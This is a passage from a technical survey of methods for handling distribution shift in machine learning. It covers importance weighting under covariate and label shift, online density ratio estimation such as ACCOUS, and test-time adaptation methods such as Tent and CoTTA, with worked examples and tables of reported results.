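Inputs unrelated to the label make this worse. Suppose the device also records which of two batteries is in use, which has no bearing on events, and the share of the second battery also rises from 20% to 90%, independently of the readings. Each case's weight is now the product of two ratios, and the effective sample size of the 1,000 cases is only about 61. In *Latent-Space Importance Weighting under Covariate Shift*, Jiao, Kang and colleagues (2026) address this by training a network on the old labels to compress the inputs into a few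 relevant features, then estimating the ratio for those features alone and fitting a weighted predictor. If the features capture everything in the inputs that predicts the label, the weighting still corrects the shift, with less noise. If they miss something, P(y|features) can differ between old and new data even though P(y|x) does not.

### Flattened and clipped weights

An easier way to reduce the noise is to make the weights less extreme. Shimodaira's 2000 paper on weighting the likelihood under covariate shift also proposed raising each weight to a power λ between 0 (no weighting) and 1 (full weighting). With λ = 0.5, the device's weights become 0.35 and 2.12, and the effective sample size rises from a quarter of the data to half. But the weighted event rate is only 0.40, so the cheap device still wrongly answers "no event". Its answer changes only if λ exceeds about 0.77. Clipping, which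 caps the weights at a maximum, involves the same compromise, since the answer is still "no event" with any cap below 2.

Shimodaira chose λ with a criterion that penalises complexity. In 2007, Sugiyama and colleagues proposed importance-weighted cross-validation, which fits the model with several values of λ and scores each fit on held-out old cases. It multiplies each error by its full weight so that the score estimates the loss on new data. The full weights make the score noisy, so the choice of λ can be unreliable when data are scarce.

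In *Handling covariate shift by model averaging*, Zhang, Xie and Zhang (2026) fit a model for each of eleven values of λ from 0 to 1, rather than choosing one value, and average the predictions, using a criterion to set each model's share. They tested this by predicting 2024 US birth weights with a linear model, using 50 to 200 labelled birth records from 2016 and 1,000 unlabelled ones from 2024. The table shows how much each method's squared error exceeded the best method's in the same trial, averaged over 1,000 trials, in thousandths of a squared kilogram.

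| Labelled records | No weighting | Full weighting | Clipped | λ by cross-validation | Average over λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 11.2 | 14.2 | 14.2 | 11.0 | 10.3 |
| 100 | 2.6 | 3.5 | 3.5 | 2.3 | 2.2 |
| 150 | 1.1 | 1.8 | 1.8 | 1.1 | 0.8 |
| 200 | 0.9 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.7 | 0.5 |

Full weighting did worse than no weighting at every sample size, and clipping the top tenth of the weights barely helped. Averaging did best throughout, but all the differences were small. The relation between the inputs and birth weight may also have changed over the eight years, which no choice of λ would correct. In simulations where that relation was fixed and the linear model was slightly wrong, using no weights worked well when data were few and noisy. Stronger weighting did relatively better as the noise fell.

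### When weighting is needed

The two versions of the device illustrate Shimodaira's general result that weighting matters when a model is misspecified, meaning that no setting of its parameters reproduces the true P(y|x). Such a model has to make errors somewhere, and the weights determine where. It converges to the best fit for the old inputs unless the data are weighted, in which case it converges to the best fit for the new ones. A correctly specified model converges to the true P(y|x) with or without weights, so the weights only add noise.

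In *When is Importance Weighting Correction Needed for Covariate Shift Adaptation?*, Gogolashvili, Zecchin and colleagues (2023) extended this result from models with a fixed number of parameters to kernel ridge regression, which covers both simple linear models and very flexible ones. They proved that the fitted function converges to the best approximation available to the model, and that this approximation depends on the weights unless the model can represent the true function. Flexibility therefore reduces the need for weighting but does not always remove it. For example, a model that can produce only smooth curves cannot represent a true relation that has a jump. They also proved that clipping the weights at a suitable level can speed up convergence.

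A model that is accurate on old data may need no correction. *Theoretical Analysis of Domain Adaptation* (Ben-David, 2012) shows that if no input has become more than k times as common, the model's error on new data is at most k times its error on old data. For the device, k is 4.5, so a model with an old error of 0.001 would have a new error of at most 0.0045. This bound is of little use when the labels are noisy. The device's old error is 0.16, so the bound guarantees only that the new error is at most 0.72.

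Unlike covariate shift, label shift changes P(y|x). *Importance Weighting Correction of Regularized Least-Squares for Target Shift* (2022) compares the two in a simulation with polynomial models. Under covariate shift, a model flexible enough to fit the true curve did as well without weights as with them. Under label shift, leaving out the weights (here ratios of label densities) raised the error considerably even for the flexible model.

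### Large neural networks

Many neural networks can fit every training label, so they too may not have to trade accuracy on some examples for accuracy on others. Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, trained networks to tell photographs of cats from dogs and gave one class up to 256 times the weight of the other. The weights strongly affected predictions early in training, but after 1,000 passes through the data, the share of test images classified as dogs no longer clearly depended on them.

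Their explanation draws on a theorem about linear classifiers. Once such a classifier gets every training case right, further training mostly makes it more confident, and the cases closest to the boundary dominate the loss. The boundary converges to the one with the widest margin between the classes, which depends on where the cases lie and not on their weights. A penalty on large parameters keeps training from reaching that point, and in the experiments it restored part of the weights' effect. Batch normalisation, which rescales values inside the network, also restored part of it, but dropout, which randomly switches off units during training, did not. Discarding cases from one class did change the predictions, so an operator with plenty of data could discard some of the old cases instead of weighting them.

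Byrd and Lipton's finding is narrower than is often assumed. They weighted cases by class, as one would for label shift, and not by input. The effect of the weights also took a long time to disappear. When they fine-tuned BERT, a pretrained language model, its predictions took over 100 passes through the training data to settle under the more extreme weights, but fine-tuning usually stops after three or four. A model fine-tuned in the usual way would therefore still respond to its weights.

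*Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning* (Xu, Ye and Ruan, 2021) later explained formally why the effect fades. According to *A Short Survey on Importance Weighting for Machine Learning* (2024), when training stops after a limited number of steps, the benefit of weighting depends on how it affects the margin and how well it balances the old and new distributions. Some recent evidence also favours weighting by input. Jiao and colleagues compared four variants of their method on six datasets, and the one that combined learned features with weights computed from those features had the highest average accuracy.

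### Inputs with little or no overlap

Weighting cannot supply information about inputs missing from the old data, such as the people over 25 in one of Cai and colleagues' census experiments.

When some new inputs never occurred in the old data, the true weights average less than 1 over the old cases. Suppose 30% of the device's new readings are "very high", a level that never occurred before. The true weights then average 0.7, because no old case represents that 30%. The weighted loss leaves those readings out entirely, and software that rescales the weights to average 1 removes the evidence that they are missing.

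When old and new inputs only partly overlap, whether reweighting works depends on the number of old cases. Adil and Błasiok (2025), in *Efficient and Provable Algorithms for Covariate Shift*, study how many old cases it takes to estimate the average of a bounded quantity, such as a fixed model's loss, over the new inputs to within ε. If 2% of new inputs have weights above 100, those inputs make up less than 0.02% of the old data, so 5,000 old cases contain, on average, fewer than one of them. In general, if a share 2ε of new inputs have weights above B, any method needs on the order of B/ε old cases, even if the operator knows both densities exactly.

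They also prove that a simple method, which sets every weight above B to zero and averages the rest, works if large weights are rare. If only a share ε of new inputs have true weights above B/4, and the estimated densities are accurate enough, then on the order of B²/ε² labelled cases suffice. This partly supports the practice of estimating two densities and dividing one by the other, because the ratios the method discards include the dangerous ones.

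Adil and Błasiok prove what they describe as the first such guarantee for weights from a logistic classifier. It applies if the old and new inputs both follow distributions from the same exponential family, such as the normal or Poisson family. The bound grows as 1/ε⁸, where ε is the acceptable error, so halving ε multiplies the bound by 256. The result shows that the method can work, but the bound is not useful for planning a sample size. The guarantees also cover only one fixed function at a time. Training compares many candidate models on the same weighted data, and one may score best because of a few heavily weighted cases.

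Adil and Błasiok also compare kernel mean matching with an unweighted method that fits a model to the old data and then averages its predictions over the new inputs. Under the standard assumptions, both methods need about the same number of cases. Practitioners often find that kernel mean matching works better, but their analysis does not explain why.

### When P(y|x) has also changed

If the overlap is good but P(y|x) has changed, weighting can turn a right answer into a wrong one. Suppose the share of high readings rises to 90% as before, while the probability of an event after a high reading falls from 0.6 to 0.2. The old labels still give a weighted event rate of 0.55, so the cheap device switches to "event". But the true rate is now 0.19, so the switch raises the error from 0.19 to 0.81. Neither the weights nor the effective sample size reveals the problem.

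*Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* (Ben-David, Luu and colleagues, 2010) constructs an extreme case. In one version, the old inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the label is "no" between 0.7 and 0.9 and "yes" everywhere else. The model must answer "yes" below some threshold and "no" above it. Its best threshold on the old data is 0.7, which is wrong only for inputs above 0.9. All the new inputs lie above 0.9. If their labels are still "yes", the unweighted model gets every one wrong and the reweighted model gets every one right. If their labels have changed to "no", the results are reversed. The learner has the same old cases and the same unlabelled new inputs either way.

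Even if P(y|x) is unchanged, a learner can fail on new data when the old and new inputs do not overlap. Ben-David and colleagues show this by placing the old and new inputs on alternate points of a fine grid. The two sets share no inputs, yet they look almost identical to any test based on intervals. Two opposite labellings of the new inputs are therefore both consistent with an unchanged P(y|x). Any algorithm has at least an even chance of getting half or more of the new cases wrong under at least one of these labellings.

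Real data with many inputs resemble that grid, because the same combination of values seldom occurs twice. Ben-David and Urner prove in *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation* that the number of cases needed can grow without limit as the number of possible combinations grows, even when the old and new data overlap well and a simple rule fits the new data perfectly. By the formula in Ben-David's 2012 lecture, a learner with 20 yes-or-no inputs that wants at most 5% error with 95% confidence could need at least 900 cases, old and new together. With 40 such inputs, it could need more than 900,000.

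These are worst cases, in which similar inputs need not share a label. Ben-David shows that if they usually do, copying the label of the nearest old case works under covariate shift without weights, given enough overlap and data. Confirming that P(y|x) is unchanged still requires new labels, but a few are often enough. Among 20 new readings from the cheap device, there should be about 11 events if the old relation still holds, and about four if the probability of an event after a high reading has fallen to 0.2.

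## Reweighting on a stream that keeps changing

Importance weighting, as described so far, needs a reasonable number of inputs from a new distribution that stays fixed. But on many streams, all the labelled data date from before deployment, and only one or a few unlabelled inputs then arrive at each step, from a distribution that may have changed again by the next. This setting is called continuous covariate shift. The operator has to estimate new weights at every step, and the hard part is deciding how many past inputs to use.

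The version of the warning device that must give the same answer for every reading illustrates the problem with estimating from too many or too few readings. Its best answer is "event" if more than 80% of readings are high and "no event" otherwise. Suppose 20% of the first 1,000 readings are high, and the share then jumps to 90%. If the operator estimates the share from all readings, the estimate passes 80% only after another 6,000. An estimate from the latest 64 readings passes it after about 55, and once all 64 come from after the jump, it gives the wrong answer only 1% of the time. An estimate from the latest eight passes it after about seven readings, but noise then makes the answer wrong 19% of the time. An estimate from a single reading would put the weight of high readings at either 5 or 0, when the correct weight is 4.5.

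### How ACCOUS chooses its history

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) proposed ACCOUS in *Adapting to Continuous Covariate Shift via Online Density Ratio Estimation*. To avoid relying on a single window of data, the method runs several density ratio estimators at once, each on a different stretch of the stream, and combines them.

1. The operator chooses a list of features φ(x), such as the outputs of a neural network's last hidden layer, and models the ratio of new to old density as exp(−θᵀφ(x)), where θ is a list of parameters.
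2. At each step, ACCOUS scores θ by how well it separates the old inputs from the newest ones:

$$L_t(\theta) = \tfrac12\Big(\operatorname{mean}_{old}\log\big(1+e^{-\theta^{\top}\varphi(x)}\big) + \operatorname{mean}_{new}\log\big(1+e^{\theta^{\top}\varphi(x)}\big)\Big)$$

3. A set of base learners tries to keep this loss low. Each runs for a fixed interval of 1, 2, 4, 8 or more steps, doubling each time, and a fresh learner then takes its place. A learner updates θ after every step, using a gradient step scaled by the gradients it has seen so far.
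4. A meta-learner averages the parameters of the learners now running, with more weight on those that have done well.
5. The averaged θ gives each old labelled case a weight, and the operator refits the predictor to the weighted cases.

The second step treats ratio estimation as an online learning problem, in which a learner chooses parameters, receives a loss and updates the parameters. The loss needs no labels, because the operator always knows which inputs are old and which are new.

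Base learners that start from scratch after a jump see only new inputs, so they soon do better than the longer-running ones, and the average moves towards them. In a quiet stretch the longer-running learners do better because they have more data. ACCOUS therefore needs neither a drift detector nor a window length. At most one learner of each length runs at a time, so there are 14 at step 10,000. The final stage takes the most computation because it refits the model on the stored training data at every step, which means 10,000 refits for a stream of 10,000 steps. For neural networks, Zhang and colleagues refitted only the final layer.

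### Dynamic regret and the limit on trackable change

Regret is the difference between a learner's total loss and that of some reference. Static regret uses the best single model in hindsight as the reference. Dynamic regret uses the best model for each step:

$$\text{dynamic regret} = \sum_{t=1}^{T}\Big(R_t(w_t) - \min_{w} R_t(w)\Big)$$

Here R_t(w) is the expected loss of model w on the distribution at step t, and w_t is the model the learner used. Suppose the share of high readings from the cheap device alternates between 20% and 90%, in stretches of equal length. The best single answer is "no event", with an average error of 0.375, so a device that always gives it has no static regret. Changing the answer with each stretch would lower the average error to 0.325, so the same device has a dynamic regret of 0.05 per reading.

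No learner can keep dynamic regret low on every possible stream, so guarantees depend on how much the distribution moves. The usual measure is the total variation V_T, the sum of all the changes from one step to the next:

$$V_T = \sum_{t=2}^{T}\int \big|p_t(x)-p_{t-1}(x)\big|\,dx$$

When the share of high readings jumps from 20% to 90%, the share of low readings falls from 80% to 10%. Each change adds 0.7, for a total of 1.4. A gradual shift between the same shares adds the same total.

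With N₀ labelled cases from before deployment, Zhang and colleagues proved that ACCOUS's average excess risk, which is its dynamic regret divided by T, is at most on the order of

$$N_0^{-1/2} + \max\left\{T^{-1/3}V_T^{1/3},\; T^{-1/2}\right\}$$

ignoring logarithmic factors. The first term reflects the limited labelled data, and no amount of streaming reduces it. The T^(−1/2) term applies when the distribution hardly moves. The remaining term is the price of following a moving distribution, and it depends only on V_T/T, the average change per step.

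The cube root comes from the same balance of noise and staleness that set the best window for labelled data. Let v be the average change per step. Weights estimated from the last n inputs have a noise error of about 1/√n and a staleness error of about nv. These are equal when n is v^(−2/3), and each is then v^(1/3).

ACCOUS can therefore handle an unlimited total amount of change, as long as that total grows more slowly than the number of steps. If the device's share of high readings jumps every 100 steps indefinitely, the bound levels off above zero. To halve that level, the jumps would have to come only every 800 steps. Helmbold and Long's condition for learning exact rules from correct labels was less strict, since halving the acceptable error cut the tolerable drift to a little under a quarter.

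A better algorithm would not avoid this limit in the worst case. In *Online Label Shift*, Baby, Garg and colleagues (2023) proved that no algorithm can guarantee a better rate for the corresponding problem in which class proportions change. For covariate shift, Zhang and colleagues give evidence that even receiving the true label after each prediction would hardly improve the rate. The method in *Retrieval-Augmented Memory for Online Learning* (2025) does use labels, but its theory assumes that total change is moderate relative to √T, which is 100 for a stream of 10,000 steps.

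The guarantee applies to an average over the whole stream. A sudden shift and a gradual one can have the same V_T, but the errors come in a burst after the sudden shift.

### Where adapting did worse than doing nothing

Zhang and colleagues tested ACCOUS on streams of 10,000 steps, repeating each test five times. Each stream mixed two fixed distributions in proportions that changed in a straight line, a square wave, a sine wave or random flips. The comparison included a frozen model, several "one-step" methods, which adapt using only the current step's inputs, and an "all-history" version, which ran a single ratio learner on the whole stream. The table shows average errors on simulated data with one input per step.

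| Pattern | Frozen | Best one-step method | All history | ACCOUS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 32.9% | 36.3% | 27.1% | 27.7% |
| Square wave | 33.2% | 35.1% | 34.8% | 29.3% |
| Sine wave | 32.8% | 35.8% | 33.2% | 31.1% |
| Random flips | 34.1% | 36.3% | 34.9% | 29.6% |

Every one-step method did worse than the frozen model on every pattern. Using all history helped only under the straight-line change, where it slightly beat ACCOUS. With five inputs per step, the best one-step method beat the frozen model on three of the four patterns, so the one-step methods' poor results were partly due to a lack of data.

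They then built streams from four real datasets, with five inputs per step. The two medical datasets are small tables of patient data. The digits stream mixes handwritten digits with photographed ones. DANN, one of the one-step methods, trains a network to find features that look alike in old and new inputs.

| Dataset and pattern | Frozen | DANN | Kernel mean matching | All history | ACCOUS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
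| Diabetes, straight line | 39.6% | 46.9% | 43.7% | 37.4% | 35.9% |
| Breast, straight line | 10.3% | 16.0% | 8.3% | 3.6% | 4.6% |
| Digits, sine wave | 10.0% | 16.7% | 8.9% | 15.4% | 7.7% |

ACCOUS beat the frozen model in all sixteen combinations of dataset and pattern, by between one and eight percentage points. DANN did worse than the frozen model in all sixteen, and the all-history version did worse in seven. The all-history version was the best method on the breast data with linear change, probably because old inputs stay useful for longer when change is slow. The diabetes result is less reliable than it looks because errors there varied between repeats with a standard deviation of more than six points.

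These streams were also favourable to adaptation. For the two medical datasets, Zhang and colleagues chose a split where a model trained on one part did badly on the other, which left plenty of room for improvement. Their one natural stream was a set of American school portraits, with photographs from before 1945 as labelled data and later ones arriving ten at a time. ACCOUS had the lowest average error. The all-history version did well at first, but its error grew after about 400 steps.

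### The assumptions and attempts to relax them

ACCOUS's guarantee requires that P(y|x) never changes, that the density ratio never exceeds a fixed limit, and that the chosen features can express the ratio exactly at every step. The first condition matters most because, as with a single shift, the weights don't show when the old labels have become wrong. Weighting is also still useful only when the predictor is misspecified.

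Even simple shifts can break the limit on the ratio. If a reading follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the mean then moves to 1, the ratio is e^(x−1/2), which grows without limit as x rises. *Unbounded Density Ratio Estimation and Its Application to Covariate Shift Adaptation* (2026) develops importance weights for unbounded ratios, but for one fixed shift, not a stream. Zhang and colleagues capped extreme weights at 100 in their experiments.

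The third assumption would hold in that example with x and a constant as the features. If the readings became more spread out instead, the logarithm of the ratio would contain x², which those features could not express. Violating the assumption seems to matter less in practice than in the proof. ACCOUS still worked in simulated tests where the old and new inputs were both mixtures of two distributions, although the ratio of two such mixtures generally lacks the required form.

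Neural networks can express many more ratios. *Optimal Neural Estimation for High-Dimensional Nonparametric Regression under Multisource Covariate Shift* (2026) cites a proof that they estimate ratios with nearly the best possible accuracy, but only if the ratio is smooth and bounded. *Anytime PAC-Bayes for Constrained Density-Ratio Networks under Covariate Shift* (2026) points out that an estimate can be accurate at each input and still be useless for training if a few weights are enormous. Its networks must satisfy fixed constraints, including that the weights average exactly 1 over the old inputs.

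*Adapting to Online Distribution Shifts in Deep Learning* (2025) applies the idea of combining learners that started at different times to any online classifier, including deep networks. It leaves learning with limited feedback to future work, so it does not replace ACCOUS on an unlabelled stream. In *Adapting to Fragmented and Evolving Data*, Khan, Syed and Durrani (2025) address what they call sequential covariate shift, where labelled training data arrive in batches with different inputs but the test distribution stays fixed. The accuracy gains they report, of up to 19%, therefore do not show that their method can track a changing test distribution.

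### Following class shares

If only the class shares change (label shift), the operator needs just one weight per class, however many inputs there are. Wu, Guo and colleagues (2021) proposed the first method for unlabelled streams of this kind in *Online Adaptation to Label Distribution Shift*. It relies on the model's confusion matrix, which records how often the model predicts each class for cases of each true class. Label shift doesn't change this matrix, so the operator can measure it on labelled data before deployment.

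For the original warning device, the matrix gives the equation used earlier to estimate the share π of events from the share s of high readings. Solved for π, it is

$$\pi = \frac{s-0.1}{0.5}$$

A single high reading gives an estimate of 1.8, and a single low one gives −0.2. Neither is a possible share, but the estimates are right on average. If 20% of readings are high, the average is 0.2 × 1.8 − 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.2.

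The operator then multiplies the model's probability for each class by the ratio of that class's new share to its old share, and rescales the results to add up to 1. In the earlier example of label shift, where events became half as common, this correctly makes the device stop warning. The operator doesn't have to refit the model, so this method needs much less computation than ACCOUS.

The single-step estimates are noisy, so the operator again has to decide how many to average. Wu and colleagues tested several choices on streams of 100,000 small photographs of dogs and cats, in which the class making up 55% of the images alternated between the two. The table shows the average error by how often the majority class switched.

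| Method | Every 100 steps | Every 1,000 | Every 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen model | 11.63% | 11.62% | 11.63% |
| Best fixed weights in hindsight | 10.25% | 10.24% | 10.24% |
| Average of all estimates | 10.27% | 10.25% | 10.33% |
| Average of last 100 | 12.15% | 8.85% | 8.46% |
| Average of last 1,000 | 10.25% | 11.16% | 7.84% |
| Average of last 10,000 | 10.26% | 10.26% | 10.83% |
| Gradient descent on the weights | 10.24% | 10.21% | 10.05% |

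A sliding window did worst when it was as long as the time between switches, because most of its estimates were then out of date for half of that time. ACCOUS avoids this problem because its learners start afresh. In its square-wave test, the meta-learner put the most weight on learners whose intervals were as long as the time between switches.

Windows also did badly on real data. When computer science papers were classified into 23 categories in order of submission, the frozen model's error was 27.2%. Using a window of 100 papers, or about four per category, raised the error to 30.1%. Averaging all past estimates reduced it to 25.6%, and gradient descent to 25.5%, both below the frozen model's error. Wu and colleagues recommended gradient descent as the most reliable choice.

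Their guarantee for it was weak, however. It covered only static regret and assumed that the loss was convex in the weights, meaning that it had no false low points in which gradient descent could get stuck. Bai, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Adapting to Online Label Shift with Provable Guarantees*, argued that this assumption can hardly ever hold. They updated the model itself, combined learners with different settings, and proved a dynamic regret on the order of V_T^(1/3)T^(2/3), with V_T now measuring the movement of the class shares. Divided by T, this is the same rate as for ACCOUS. A second version has a bound of

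$$V_T^{1/3}\,G_T^{1/3}\,T^{1/3}$$

where G_T is small if the past is a good guide to the next step, as with seasonal change, and at worst grows in proportion to T. The worst-case limit therefore leaves room for improvement on streams with a pattern.

Baby and colleagues returned to reweighting, but separated estimating the class shares from choosing the model. Their method smooths the noisy estimates over stretches in which the shares seem stable, then reweights the output of any classifier, even a random forest. In tests of 1,000 steps with ten inputs each, on small photographs whose class shares flipped at random, its error was 10%, compared with 16% for the frozen model and 11% when using the plain average of all past estimates. Knowing the true shares would have given 5.4%, so nearly half of the method's error came from not knowing them.

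Adapting did harm in other cases from the same tests. On handwritten digits whose class shares flipped at random, the frozen model had an error of 4.9%. Wu and colleagues' gradient descent had 6.2%, though with wide variation between runs, and Bai and colleagues' two methods had 5.2% and 5.4%. Baby and colleagues' method did better than the frozen model, at 4.4%. Baby and colleagues had deliberately set aside little labelled data for adaptation, and the competing methods improved when given more.

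Later work extends this approach in several directions:

- *Online Feature Updates Improve Online (Generalized) Label Shift Adaptation* (2024) also updates the network's features during use.
- *Bayesian-based Online Label Shift Estimation with Dynamic Dirichlet Priors* (2025) replaces the confusion matrix with an iterative estimate of the class shares that starts from a prior belief about them.
- *Learning under Target Shift* (2026) covers numerical outcomes instead of classes, but only for a single fixed shift.

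*Label Shift Aware Adaptation for Online Zero-shot Learning with Contrastive Language-Image Pre-Training* (2026) corrects the class shares for CLIP, a network that matches images with written descriptions, without further training. It argues that broadly trained models suffer less from covariate shift because their training data cover most of the inputs they will receive. A model can still be inaccurate on covered inputs that were rare in training.

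An operator may not know whether the inputs, the class shares or both are changing. *Factorizable joint shift revisited* (Tasche, 2026) analyses a model that allows for both, in which the ratio of the new joint density to the old is a function of x times a function of y. Such a shift arises when a label shift follows a covariate shift, or the reverse. The analysis covers a single change from one distribution to another, so it does not yet provide a way to track both kinds of change on a stream.

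### Fresh labels from another stream

Some operators keep receiving labels, but for different cases from the ones they need to predict. A factory might inspect the output of a few machines and want predictions for another. In this setting, called multistream classification, the labelled streams are the sources and the unlabelled stream is the target. Early methods applied kernel mean matching or a similar ratio estimator to one source and the target.

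Yu, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *Online Boosting Adaptive Learning under Concept Drift for Multistream Classification*, present OBAL, a method that learns from several sources. OBAL rescales each source's inputs so that their covariance matches the target's, then trains a classifier on each rescaled source. It repeatedly lowers the weight of source cases that the combined classifiers get wrong, on the assumption that these cases conflict with the target. This may discount cases that are relevant but hard to classify. During use, OBAL monitors the errors on each source with DDM and adds a new classifier after an alarm. It also uses two windows to monitor the target's inputs, and if these change, it discards all its classifiers and starts again.

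OBAL assumes that P(y|x) is the same in every stream at any given time. P(y|x) can still change over time if it changes in every stream at once, because the sources' labels will reveal the change. But if one machine wears out in a way that the inspected machines do not, and its sensor readings look the same as before, OBAL will keep predicting from a relation that no longer holds for that machine. ACCOUS's labels all date from before deployment, so they cannot reveal even a change shared by every stream.

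## Models that update on their own predictions

ACCOUS refits its predictor to stored labelled cases. Many deployed models come without such cases because the training data are private or too large to ship. Test-time adaptation updates a model during use from unlabelled inputs alone. For a neural network, the update can use only the network's weights, the new inputs and its own predictions.

Most of the evidence comes from image classifiers. The usual test, ImageNet-C, applies 15 kinds of corruption, such as noise, blur and fog, to photographs from 1,000 classes. Corruption changes how a picture looks but not what it shows, so this is covariate shift.

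### Recomputing normalisation statistics

Many networks contain batch normalisation layers, which rescale each internal feature z:

$$z' = \gamma\,\frac{z-\mu}{\sigma}+\beta$$

The network learns the scale γ and the shift β during training, and stores each feature's mean μ and standard deviation σ. The mildest form of test-time adaptation replaces the stored μ and σ with those of the new inputs. It needs no loss function and leaves the learned weights unchanged.

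Suppose the warning device normalises its readings this way, with low coded as 0 and high as 1. In training, 20% of readings are high, so μ is 0.2 and σ is 0.4. Low readings become −0.5 and high ones 2, and the device warns above 0.75. A new sensor reports 5 for low and 8 for high. With the old statistics, the device would warn every time. Normalising with the new statistics, μ = 5.6 and σ = 1.2, gives −0.5 and 2 again.

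If the sensor instead stays the same but 90% of readings are high, the new mean is 0.9 and the new standard deviation is 0.3. A high reading then becomes 0.33, and the device stops warning. Its error rises from 0.37 to 0.55. The method treats every change in a feature's average as a sensor fault, so it makes predictions worse when the mix of cases has changed instead.

Schneider, Rusak and colleagues (2020), in *Improving robustness against common corruptions by covariate shift adaptation*, tested the method on ImageNet-C. A standard network's accuracy rose from 39.2% to 48.6% with statistics from eight images at a time, and to 50.7% with statistics from all images with the same corruption. For small batches they blended old and new statistics:

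$$\bar\mu = \frac{N}{N+n}\,\mu_{old} + \frac{n}{N+n}\,\mu_{new}$$

Here n is the number of new images, and N is the weight given to the old statistics, measured in images. With N set to 16, even a single new image helped.

Shuffling the corruptions together removed the gain, because no single set of statistics suits a mixed batch. The gain also disappeared for networks pretrained on 3.5 billion Instagram images.

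### Tent: minimising entropy

Tent, which Wang, Shelhamer and colleagues (2020), in *Tent*, introduced, also recomputes the statistics, but then changes γ and β in every normalisation layer. These make up less than 1% of the network's parameters. After each batch, Tent takes one gradient step to lower the average entropy of the predictions:

$$H = -\sum_c p_c \log p_c$$

where p_c is the predicted probability of class c. With two classes, a 60–40 prediction has an entropy of 0.67, a 90–10 prediction 0.33 and a certain one 0. Tent therefore makes the model more confident in whatever it already tends to predict.

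This helps if confident predictions are usually right, as they were on the corrupted photographs that Wang, Shelhamer and colleagues examined. It would not suit the warning device, because the correct probability of an event after a high reading is 0.6, and pushing the prediction towards 1 would only worsen its calibration.

On ImageNet-C, Tent's error was 44.0%, compared with 49.9% for updating the normalization statistics alone. A network trained on photographed house numbers misread 18.2% of handwritten digits, and Tent cut that to 10.0%. In the opposite direction, from handwritten digits to house numbers, Tent raised the error from 71.3% to 79.8%, since the network could learn little from its own predictions when most of them were wrong.

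### CoTTA: learning from a slowly moving copy

The ImageNet-C tests of Tent reset the model to its original weights before each corruption. In *Continual Test-Time Domain Adaptation*, Wang, Fink and colleagues (2022) ran 15 corruptions in sequence without resetting it. On small photographs from 100 classes, Tent's error rose from 37% on the first corruption to 90% on the last. Updating only the normalisation statistics gave an error of 41% on the last corruption.

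CoTTA trains on pseudo-labels, which are the model's own predictions used as if they were true labels. One copy of the network, the teacher, produces the pseudo-labels, and a second copy, the student, learns from them.

1. The teacher predicts the class of each new image. If the original network is unsure about the image, CoTTA averages the teacher's predictions over 32 randomly altered versions of it.
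2. The student takes a gradient step to bring its probabilities p closer to the teacher's probabilities q, with the loss −Σ q_c log p_c.
3. The teacher's weights move a small fraction of the way, typically a thousandth, towards the student's.
4. A random 1% of the student's weights return to their original values.

CoTTA can update every weight in the network. It assumes an average over many past versions of the student predicts better than the latest version and stays reliable as the stream goes on. CoTTA's error on the last corruption was 33.5%. In a similar test with ten classes, using this average as the teacher lowered Tent's mean error from 20.7% to 18.3%. Adding altered images then lowered it to 17.4%, and returning weights to their original values lowered it to 16.2%.

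### How a model collapses

Hoang, Vo and Do (2023), in *Persistent Test-time Adaptation in Recurring Testing Scenarios*, define collapse as the point where a model stops predicting some classes that still occur in the data. It develops in stages:

1. A shift in the inputs makes some predictions wrong, and some of these are confident.
2. The model trains on its wrong predictions as if they were right, so it repeats them on similar inputs.
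3. Classes that the model over-predicts gain training examples, and the others lose them.
4. A class that the model no longer predicts supplies no examples that could bring it back. In the end the model may give one answer to everything.

Hoang and colleagues analysed this process in a simple classifier that assigns each reading to the class with the nearer centre. Suppose two equally common classes have centres at 0 and 4, so the boundary is at 2. A disturbance then makes the classifier assign a random fifth of the second class to the first. The readings assigned to the first class now average 0.67. As the classifier updates, the first centre moves towards that value and the boundary moves towards 2.33, which puts more of the second class on the wrong side.

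If the share of mistakes stayed fixed, the first centre would stop at 0.67. Collapse requires that share to keep growing, which the moving boundary makes more likely. After collapse, one class centred at 2 covers all the data. Hoang and colleagues created the mistakes by flipping labels, so their analysis shows what a growing share of mistakes leads to, but not how often this happens in practice.

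Tent's loss cannot be used to detect collapse, because the loss is the entropy of the model's predictions, and a model that always gives the same answer with complete confidence has zero entropy, the lowest possible value. Niu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Adapt in the Wild*, found a sign of collapse in the gradients, which often exploded and then shrank rapidly as it happened. They suspect that a few noisy inputs with very large gradients disrupt the adaptation.

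### Small batches, runs of one class and long streams

Small batches make the normalisation statistics noisy, so the model learns from more wrong predictions. In *Temporal Test-Time Adaptation with State-Space Models* (2024), the accuracy of methods that rely on these statistics fell almost to chance on satellite images when batches were smallest. Small batches also mean more updates for the same number of inputs. Networks with layer or group normalisation avoid this noise because they rescale each input separately. Niu and colleagues found them more stable, but under severe corruption Tent could still make them give the same answer for every input.

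When a batch contains only one class, the statistics absorb the features that distinguish that class, much as the device's new mean absorbed its high readings. The model can also lower its loss by predicting that class for every input. Video often produces long runs of a single class. *ADVMEM* (2025) built a benchmark from sequences of frames that follow one object, and most methods lost a great deal of accuracy when the frames were also corrupted.

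Errors have more time to build up over long streams, and updating the teacher slowly only delays this. If each update sets the teacher's weights to 0.999 times their old values plus 0.001 times the student's, the original weights make up 37% of the average after 1,000 updates and less than 1% after 5,000. The rest comes from earlier versions of the student, including their errors.

### Returning to the original weights

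*RDumb* (Press, Schneider and colleagues, 2023) showed how much of the field's apparent progress depended on short tests. Its benchmark, Continually Changing Corruptions (CCC), has runs of 7.5 million images, ten times as long as the usual sequence. Each image has two corruptions, and one fades as the other strengthens over successive images. The researchers adjusted the mixture so that a frozen network's accuracy stayed near 34%, 17% or 2% throughout a run.

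The RDumb method returns the whole network to its original weights every 1,000 updates. Between resets it uses ETA, a variant of Tent that skips uncertain predictions and those that resemble the average of earlier ones. EATA is ETA with a penalty for moving away from the original weights. The table shows average accuracy.

| Method | Usual sequence | CCC, easy | CCC, medium | CCC, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
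| Frozen network | 18.0% | 34.1% | 17.3% | 1.5% |
| New statistics only | 31.5% | 42.6% | 27.9% | 6.8% |
| Tent | 15.6% | 3.9% | 1.4% | 0.5% |
| CoTTA | 34.0% | 14.9% | 7.7% | 1.1% |
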